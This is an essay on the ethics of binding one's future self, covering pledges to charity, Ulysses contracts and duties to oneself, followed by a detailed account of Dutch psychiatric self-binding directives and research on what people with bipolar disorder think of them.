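A person might bind a later self because that self will be morally worse. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in a blog post, *Future Self Paternalism*. One of his examples is the economist Robert Fogel, who chose after graduating to work for a left-wing youth organisation instead of joining his father's meat-packing business. His father pointed out that Fogel could earn much more in the business and hire several activists with the extra money. Fogel saw some sense in this but feared that he would give less each year until he gave nothing. Hanson's other example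 is the philosopher Toby Ord, who wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least a tenth of their income to charities working in poor countries.

People usually justify overriding someone's choice by saying the person is ignorant or irrational. Hanson objected that Fogel and Ord should have expected their later selves to be just as intelligent and rational as they were, and better informed. He asked how they could expect those selves to be so much more biased that force would be appropriate.

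Replying in the comments, Ord accepted that some biases affect the young more than the old, but he saw no evidence that they were affecting him here. He thought that refusing to decide whenever bias was possible would be the worst policy of all. His main answer was that he expected his later self to have worse preferences and to act in a way that it would itself see as less moral, so he was "happy to coerce my future self". He did not claim to have truer beliefs than that later self.

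This answers the point about information. A man of 50 may know far more about poverty than he did at 25 but care less about it, in which case his extra knowledge is no reason to release him from the pledge. The pledge also differs from ordinary paternalism because it is meant to benefit other people. But hardly anyone thinks a private citizen may force a stranger to give away a tenth of his income, however good the cause. Ord's argument therefore works only if he has more authority over his later self than over a stranger.

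The reply is weaker if his moral views change because he meets a better argument. Suppose that at 50 he becomes convinced that he should spend the money on his own children. He no longer thinks that keeping it is wrong, and he has heard arguments that his younger self had not. Ord admitted that something like this might happen. He noted that people are biased towards moral claims that suit them, which gives the younger self some reason to distrust the change. But if the younger self could dismiss every argument for keeping the money as self-serving, even a correct argument could not release the older one.

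Such suspicion is appropriate only when the new view would save him money. If he came to believe that a tenth of his income would do more good spent on preventing pandemics, he would still be giving away the same amount. A pledge to one kind of charity would stop him from acting on that belief. Someone who fears becoming selfish can avoid this problem by pledging a tenth of his income to whatever cause seems best at the time.

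Ord's proposal also left him able to break the pledge. If he broke it for a poor reason, he would feel bad and others would think less of him, but he would break it if he needed a year's salary to avoid dying. A good enough moral argument might release him too, provided he could convince the people whose opinion he cared about.

Few people of 20 would want to be held to what they wanted at 12, and at 40 they may feel the same about what they wanted at 20. Critics of pledges that bind a later self suggest keeping a diary of one's reasons instead, so that the older self can decide whether they still persuade. Someone in Ord's position can answer that he expects to go on believing in helping others, but to feel a growing pull to spend money on himself and those around him. The pledge would hold him to something he had thought right all along. A diary would not be enough, because he would agree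 with his earlier reasons and still keep the money. This answer is good as long as his prediction is right. If he has changed his mind by 40, he is in the same position as a 20-year-old held to what he wanted at 12, except that he was an adult when he made the pledge.

### Values the later self still has

*Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall 2023) defines a Ulysses contract as an arrangement in which one person gets another to hold her to her present intentions and to ignore her if she later tries to withdraw. As a general test of authority, Franklin-Hall argues that a person has the authority to make such a contract only insofar as her earlier will expresses the values that are still hers at the later time better than her later will does.

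A smoker who still values her health when she reaches for a cigarette meets this condition. Ord does too, if his later self still believes in giving. The nobleman does not if he has really lost his socialism, however admirable it was. The objection that binding a later self is like coercing a stranger fails when the condition is met, because the values that justify the binding are the later self's own. The earlier self is only in a better position to act on them.

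It can be hard to tell which values are still someone's own. The nobleman may say that he has outgrown socialism, while his wife suspects that he still believes in it and has grown fond of comfort. In an article in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2024), Franklin-Hall asks whether the former values of a person with dementia still affect what is good for them. One man, Mr Amato, used to think privacy essential to a dignified life, and now walks around his care home half-dressed without minding. Franklin-Hall argues that Mr Amato has revised the old value only if he can still understand it and reflect on it critically. If he cannot, it remains his last authentic verdict and still affects what is good for him. By that standard, a nobleman who can explain why he was a socialist and why he no longer is has revised his values, and the earlier ones have no further claim on him.

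The nobleman would complain that this leaves him unprotected against what he feared. He wanted to bind a man who had sincerely stopped caring, and under Franklin-Hall's condition that man is free because he is sincere. The complaint is stronger if he expects to become cruel rather than merely conservative. But other people may restrain a cruel man to protect his victims, whether or not his earlier self gave permission, because the condition limits only what the earlier self can authorise.

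### The claim to an open present

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, is more concerned with the imbalance of power. An earlier self can restrict a later one, but the later one can't restrict it in return because it comes second. Viganò regards both as agents with an equal claim to act on their own principles. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had argued that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate by closing off important options before their children are old enough to choose. Viganò gives later selves a corresponding right to an open present.

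The earlier self need not keep every option open, but it has to protect what a person needs to pursue any set of principles, such as health, adequate education, an income and basic rights. A young athlete may devote herself to her sport as long as she also gets enough schooling to change course later. By the same reasoning, someone may stake £200 on giving up smoking but should not sign a contract that would take away her livelihood. Viganò also thinks that a later self whose core principles have changed is entitled to abandon the earlier self's plans. A heavy penalty would make that entitlement very hard to use.

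Feinberg did not extend the right to an open future to adults. He held that an adult's present autonomy takes precedence even over his probable future good. Every serious choice, such as having a child or emigrating, does close off some of what a later self might have wanted. Viganò replies that a future self, like a child, cannot defend its interests against the person deciding for it, and that her principle still leaves the present self free to pursue its own aims.

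Viganò's account of the later self's entitlement is less helpful on temptation. She writes that if the two selves have the same core principles, it would make no sense for the later one to stop pursuing plans that she herself wants to carry out. But smokers do this when they relapse. A penalty that prevents relapse serves the principles of both selves and protects the smoker's health, so the later self's claim to an open present may count in favour of the penalty.

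Paul Schofield defends a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*. He holds that people owe it to themselves not to harm themselves later or hamper their later choices, and he counts the young nobleman among those who fail in this duty. Critics find the view too strict. They argue that it isn't wrong to take a medicine that cures a severe illness today but has moderately bad side effects later, even though the later self will suffer them and never agreed to. They think people may burden their later selves if their lives go better on the whole. This would allow many penalties against temptation, but it leaves the nobleman's case unresolved, because his two selves disagree about what a better life would be.

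### Promising oneself

If a resolution were a promise to oneself, the later self would be breaking its word by deviating, and a penalty would only enforce what it already owed. Hobbes saw the difficulty with this in the seventeenth century, when he wrote that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. The philosopher Marcus Singer turned the point into an argument in 1959:

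1. If one person has a duty to another, the second has a right against the first.
2. Whoever has a right can give it up, and so release the other person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

So nobody can have a duty to himself. Singer thought that people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing their determination.

Many philosophers, often following Kant, reply that nobody can waive certain duties to oneself, such as self-respect. Even if they are right, this hardly helps with a resolution to run every morning, because the recipient of a promise can normally waive it. Schofield suggests instead that people owe some duties to themselves at other times. A young smoker cannot waive a duty to her older self, because she does not yet see things from that self's position. But that duty restrains the earlier self. If the later self owed a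 duty to the earlier one, nobody could cancel it, because the earlier self would no longer be there to do so, and the runner would have a duty to her January self to run even with a fracture.

Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that duties to oneself can bind even though people can release themselves from them. Schofield had compared someone with such a duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to his own handcuffs. Schaab answers with the case of Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother has ridiculed it, and afterwards blames himself. If destroying the painting automatically cancelled his duty to preserve it, he would never have had a reason to do so, and his self-blame would be hard to understand. Connie Rosati thinks a promise to oneself binds until it is released, as a debt to a friend does. The debtor is bound until the friend lets him off, even if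 the friend would do so at any moment.

Other philosophers hold that a release is valid only if the person gives it properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a diabetic who craves cake, tells herself that a piece or two will do no harm, and later feels guilty. On this view, she was too careless to release herself. But someone who promised herself to save up for a laptop and then got a pay rise could release herself without guilt.

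A promise to oneself would then work like a good escape clause, giving way to reasons and not to cravings. But the later self would still be the only judge of which was which. An outside penalty transfers the power of release from the later self to somebody else. That leaves open whether this person should release the later self when asked, which is the problem the nobleman's wife faced.

### Elster's second thoughts

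Elster, who did much to interest philosophers in precommitment, later came to doubt how far the idea applies beyond individuals. Spinoza had compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks the law, and a constitution can similarly be seen as a nation binding itself. But Elster came to think that the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their political opponents or later generations. Those generations never agreed to be bound, so treating the nation as a single self gives the framers an authority they may not have.

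He also noted that nations tend to write constitutions in times of upheaval, when passions run high, so the framers may be less clear-headed than the people they bind. Likewise, a person may make a vow in a fit of religious enthusiasm or just after a frightening diagnosis, and have to live with it once calm. The self that does the binding is then the less clear-headed one, the reverse of the usual case in which a sober self restrains a drunken one.

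These doubts apply to only some self-binding. The smoker who hands over £200 binds only herself, and she can first wait a month to see whether she still wants to. Schelling mentioned a similar safeguard for hasty contracts, which would take effect only after the person had confirmed them several times at set intervals. This would keep people from binding themselves in a passing mood against their settled wishes, but it would not have stopped the nobleman, whose socialism lasted for years.

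### A price or a ban

Under the nobleman's document, only his wife can release his later self. Suppose it had let him keep the rest of the estates if he gave a tenth of the land to the peasants. He could then have acted on his new views by accepting that penalty, and his wife would not have had to choose between his earlier and later selves. A penalty also respects the entitlement to abandon old plans that Viganò describes, provided that the later self can bear it. Schelling thought that vows enforceable only by damages, and not by making people perform them, might work less well but would threaten society less.

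But a threat can leave someone a choice and still be wrong. A robber who demands money or a life leaves his victim a choice, but he does wrong because he threatens to take something the victim has a right to. A deposit may be different. Suppose the woman of 25 would otherwise have spent her £10,000 on travel. By staking it, she gives her later self a chance to have money that would have been gone, on condition that she stays out of banking. To the woman of 40, this is closer to a conditional offer than to a threat. If the younger woman had instead signed a contract to pay £10,000 out of her wages at 40, she would have been staking money that only her later self would earn.

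On this argument, a deposit is easier to justify than a legal claim of the same size. This is consistent with the law, under which, as Schelling notes, people may not assign their earnings or contract themselves into servitude. The argument is less convincing if she would otherwise have saved the £10,000, because her later self then loses money she would have had. Even so, few people believe they owe their later selves everything they could have saved.

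The size of the penalty matters too. A penalty that one person would hardly notice could make another lose her home, and it amounts to a ban for someone who cannot pay it.

Force is sometimes easier to justify than a penalty. If a friend has promised to keep a drunk man's car keys, he should keep them when the man asks for them back, and it would be absurd to hand them over and fine the man £200 instead. A fine would not have helped Ahab either, since he would have paid anything to make the sailors stop. A penalty suits a later self that can weigh it and may have good reasons to pay it. When pain, drink or, in some psychiatric cases, illness prevents the later self from weighing the penalty, and the harm would be irreversible, a penalty may be useless and the earlier self has a better case for asking others to use force.

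### When others have relied on the promise

Nobody else is worse off if the runner gives up, but a builder who abandons a contract may leave a client who has already sold her old house. She has a claim on him because she made plans based on what he said and would lose out if he changed his mind, whether or not his earlier self was wiser or more authentic than his later one. Schelling quotes Charles Fried's argument that being able to commit themselves makes people freer, because others can then rely on their promises.

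The theory of successive selves seems to threaten this claim, since the later builder could say that he never promised anything. Beck warned that on Parfit's principles nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. The law of inheritance suggests an answer. Creditors can claim against a dead parent's estate before the heirs receive it, though the heirs do not usually have to pay the debts themselves. A later self takes over the earlier one's savings, skills and good name, so it seems fair that it should take over the debts too. Parfit himself remarked that if people can inherit their parents' commitments, later selves can also inherit commitments.

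This supports compensating people who relied on a promise more clearly than it supports making the later self keep it. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that most theories of promise and contract overstate how far long-term commitments enhance autonomy. People keep revising their values and plans, and a binding promise serves the older ones at the expense of the newer. If that is right, the client's loss is a good reason for the builder to pay her, but his earlier enthusiasm for the job does not increase what he owes.

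An earlier self could also encourage others to rely on its promises in order to bind the later self. The young nobleman might have announced his gift to the peasants, knowing that some of them would turn down work elsewhere and wait for the land. They would then have a claim against the older man whether or not he is the same person, though it would cover what they had lost by waiting and not necessarily the whole estate. A charity that hired staff because of Ord's pledge would have a similar complaint if he stopped giving without notice. He could avoid this by giving the charity time to find other donors, and would not have to keep the pledge for life.

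## Self-binding directives in psychiatric care

During a manic episode, a person with bipolar disorder may give away her savings and refuse treatment because she has never felt better. Once she recovers, she may wish her doctors had treated her anyway. While she is well, she can make a self-binding directive, a document in which she asks and authorises them to treat her during a future episode even if she objects.

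Advocates have promoted self-binding directives, also known as Ulysses contracts, since the 1970s. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, they differ from other psychiatric advance directives partly because a patient cannot revoke one in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Few countries provide for them in law. The Netherlands has done so since 2008 and introduced new rules in 2020.

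### How a directive works under Dutch law

The Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, published on the government site Officiële bekendmakingen, allows anyone aged sixteen or over to make a self-binding directive if she has decision-making capacity, which it describes as being capable of reasonably assessing her own interests in the matter. She writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care, and an independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she has capacity. She, the clinician and the care provider's medical director then sign the directive, and the public prosecutor receives a copy.

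The patient and clinician have to specify when she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, what care she may receive and for how long, and what will end it. They also name the relatives or friends to contact and give the directive an expiry date. Compulsory care can include medication, admission to hospital, seclusion, searches, and limits on visitors or phone use. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) quotes a psychologist whose patient had listed manic symptoms and stopping her medication among her warning signs. If these appeared, staff were to admit her and start a specified drug immediately.

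When the signs appear, the procedure is as follows:

1. The clinician, who will usually notice them first, informs the medical director, who asks the public prosecutor to prepare an application to the court.
2. A psychiatrist who has not treated the patient for at least a year reports on her condition.
3. The prosecutor decides within four weeks whether she meets the legal criteria for compulsory care and, if so, applies to the court.
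4. A judge hears the patient and her lawyer and rules within three working days, instead of the usual three weeks.
5. If the judge agrees, staff may treat her against her will for up to six months. She has no ordinary right of appeal.

The judge applies the same criteria as for a patient without a directive. A mental disorder must be leading to serious harm, and compulsory care must be a last resort, proportionate and likely to work. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* describes the harm criterion as a risk of harm, so the judge need not wait for harm to occur. Some of the people van Melle and colleagues interviewed believed that a directive allows treatment before a patient would otherwise qualify for it. The text of the law offers little support for this belief, though a directive may help persuade a judge that apparently mild signs have led to serious harm before.

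The *Memorie van toelichting* (explanatory memorandum) to a draft bill amending the law, published on Internetconsultatie.nl, describes the general principle that staff respect the wishes of a patient with capacity unless her life is in acute danger or she poses a considerable risk to others. If she resists and lacks capacity, staff should in principle follow the directive. A patient who still has capacity should therefore normally be able to refuse, whatever she signed earlier.

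She can also withdraw the directive before it expires, but she needs a new certificate of capacity and the same three signatures, just as she did to make it. Saying during a manic episode that she has changed her mind does not cancel it. The smoker who gave a friend £200 can get out of the arrangement much more easily, because the friend can return the money.

Dutch law protects patients from harm at least as much as it upholds the decisions of their earlier selves. A patient's earlier request for treatment can override a later refusal. According to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, patients have also been able to refuse treatment in advance since 1995, but doctors can override the refusal if the criteria for compulsory care are met. A judge can also order care that the patient did not plan for if the planned care would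 not prevent the harm.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 were undecided and 90 were against. The researchers examined the reasons given by 565 of these respondents, many of whom gave more than one.

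| Reason or concern | In favour (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking can be valid during illness | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Problems with drafting or using a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Threat to rights, autonomy or self-respect | under 1% | 19% | 40% |

Most supporters said their judgement when well was their real judgement. One, who already used such an arrangement, said, "It gives back the power to me."

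Half of the people who opposed self-binding directives had practical objections. For example, they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Others objected to the idea itself. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another valued mania as a happy and productive time, and expected psychiatrists to press for a directive that covered it as well as depression. A few worried instead that an old plan would stop doctors from giving the treatment a patient needed.

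These opponents had no more experience of compulsory treatment than the supporters. A quarter had been formally detained, compared with 36 per cent of the supporters. But the survey cannot show how common either view is. Only 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it, even counting carers, and most of those whose reasons the researchers analysed were white British. The researchers also introduced the question by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. They then asked whether others should respect a person's care plan even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode, but did not mention detention or force. Some people who agreed might not approve of compulsory medication.

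The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning, but it rejects the concept of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues argue that the survey challenges this position, because many patients accept that they lose capacity and want others to step in when they do. This is a good argument for allowing directives for people who want them, but it does not justify compulsory treatment of people who have never agreed to it. People who want a directive also need protection from pressure to agree to more than they intend.

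### Experience in the Netherlands

Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals and one policy expert between 2020 and 2021. They believe theirs is the first study of people with experience of legally enforceable directives. They list earlier studies that covered professionals' views, each of which included five to nineteen professionals and took place where directives were not legally enforceable.

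*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compared research in the Netherlands, Germany and England. Patients and professionals mostly thought the benefits of the directives outweighed the risks. They said directives gave patients more say in their care, improved relations with clinicians and made compulsory care less humiliating. Having a directive also reassured some patients enough to continue treatment voluntarily, which could make force unnecessary. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) reports that the findings overlapped a great deal, although only the Netherlands, of the three countries, uses such directives.

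The patients in the Dutch study were probably inclined to favour directives. All of them had chosen to make one, so the study left out people who had considered a directive and decided against it. The researchers found the patients through their clinicians, and three patients worked as peer experts in mental health institutions.

Much of the criticism was about directives that had failed when they were needed. In one case, hospital staff took a week to learn that a patient had used her directive to request medication on admission. A patient's preferred drug or hospital may be unavailable, or the illness may take an unexpected form. One man had asked for a drug that treats the side effects of antipsychotics, rather than for an antipsychotic. He did not get it, and told the interviewer he no longer expected psychiatrists to follow his directive.

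The procedure can also be too slow. An episode may become serious within days, but the prosecutor alone can take up to four weeks. One nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment at once, but the authorisation did not arrive within three days. The mayor can order emergency care if the danger is immediate, but by then the patient has missed the early treatment she wanted.

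Members of the same research team have proposed that the patient's psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. The draft bill on Internetconsultatie.nl would let the clinician start compulsory care once the prosecutor had applied to the court, without waiting for the ruling. This would save at most three working days, though the bill would also simplify some of the earlier steps. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012), an article on the earlier Dutch rules, had already objected that too much detailed regulation threatens patients' empowerment.

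No one yet knows whether directives improve patients' lives. The interviews and surveys recorded opinions and did not compare the later health of patients with and without a directive, so they cannot show whether directives prevent suicides, shorten hospital stays or reduce the use of force. Comparing these groups would be difficult in the Netherlands, because very few patients have made a directive and doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* (2023) describes a review of arguments for and against directives, and *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) compares policies, so neither shows how directives affect patients.

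### Judging the signs

Patients and professionals told van Melle and colleagues that it can be hard to decide whether the signs described in a directive are present. One patient's directive allowed for a little excitement, but she found it difficult to tell where normal excitement ended. Another patient's sister warned clinicians that the patient was becoming ill. The clinicians had seen the patient the day before and disagreed, but within weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

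A sign that precedes most episodes may still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a patient has two episodes in a hundred weeks. She sleeps very little at the start of nine episodes in ten, but also in one ordinary week in twenty. Over the hundred weeks, poor sleep will lead to about 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so nearly three alarms in four are false. If a psychiatrist then recognises nine in ten real episodes and nine in ten false alarms, about three-quarters of the alarms the psychiatrist confirms will be real. This second check greatly reduces mistakes, but the illness can get worse while the patient waits for it.

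### Losing capacity and changing one's mind

The case for overriding a patient's refusal is that she can no longer make the decision. A runner who stops because of a stress fracture can still assess her interests and decide, and so can a woman of 40 who wants to work for a bank despite pledging at 25 not to. The justification for a directive therefore does not apply to them, however firmly they once asked others to ignore a later change of mind.

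A patient with a directive may also refuse treatment because she has learned something new. Suppose a blood test shows that her usual drug is damaging her kidneys, and she refuses to take it. Her directive predicted that she would refuse treatment when ill, so staff may take the refusal as a sign of relapse. If they treat it as proof, they will dismiss any reason she gives. They have to assess separately whether she understands her condition and the treatment and can weigh one against the other.

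Most supporters in the survey described a clear shift in their thinking during severe episodes. Only twelve respondents worried about how to confirm that a patient had lost capacity when doctors used her directive. But people wrote about episodes they remembered as severe, and directives are often meant to start treatment early, when the loss of capacity is least obvious. One undecided respondent had sometimes been unwell but still perfectly able to make decisions. The Dutch memorandum notes that capacity fluctuates and depends on the decision, so any test measures it only at one moment.

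Gergel and colleagues describe proposals to rely less on capacity by enforcing a directive whether or not the patient has capacity, enforcing it when the risk is high enough, or giving her long-term values priority over those she holds when unwell. These proposals would make early treatment easier, but they would also bring directives closer to the nobleman's document, because a person could lose control of her treatment while still able to think clearly. Most respondents seem to have assumed that patients must lose capacity before a directive is enforced.

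### Force and penalties

A penalty would be useless in many of the cases for which people write directives, because a manic patient who expects to make a fortune next week may not care about losing £10,000. Force can still work in these cases because it doesn't depend on what she cares about at the time.

A mistake is also more serious when the arrangement relies on force, because nobody can give back three weeks in a locked ward the way a bank returned a deposit in the Philippine smoking trial. It therefore makes sense to require a psychiatrist and a judge for a directive, even though a friend with a test strip may be enough for a £200 stake.

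People who design penalties could still borrow from the Dutch rules. An expiry date would protect the woman who made a pledge about banking at 25, because she would have to decide every few years whether to renew it. A directive also gives the power of release to people with a duty to examine the request, who are less likely to be swayed by sympathy or a bribe than a friend holding a stake. Patients can also improve their directives with experience. One patient who spoke to van Melle and colleagues had added detail after each episode, including which drugs suited her. A smoker who has relapsed several times could similarly use that experience to choose his stake and exceptions, but someone who makes a single irrevocable pledge can't revise it.

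### Who could judge a change of values

The nobleman in effect wanted a directive against his own future conservatism, with his wife to enforce it. A psychiatrist could have told her whether an illness explained the change, but would have had no special knowledge of whether socialism is right. Even in psychiatry, illness can be hard to separate from values. The respondent who valued his mania disagreed with psychiatrists partly about what makes a life go well.

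A relative may know a person's earlier values best and be the first to notice a change, as the patient's sister was. But relatives have their own interests. One respondent who rejected directives described her family as very controlling, and a nobleman's wife who wants to keep the estates would be a poor judge of his conversion. A court is more independent but needs a test to apply, and the Dutch test would not cover the nobleman, since he has no disorder and harms nobody by keeping his land.

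After an episode, patients usually regain capacity and can then say whether the treatment was right and rewrite the directive. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified. Such approval does not settle whether the treatment was right, as Schelling's doubts about Ahab suggest, but it is better evidence than the earlier self's prediction alone. The nobleman's case lacks this check because he never returns to his old views, and an agent that has rewritten its own values may not return to its old views either.

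Outsiders can investigate how a change of values came about even when the change is permanent. A doctor may find a brain injury, and a court can hear evidence of deception or undue pressure. Outsiders can also ask whether the later self still understands the values it gave up, which is Franklin-Hall's standard for a genuine revision. If it does, and it rejected those values by thinking about them, nobody can claim that it has lost the capacity to decide. The woman could still forfeit a deposit, because its holder only has to check whether she has joined a bank.
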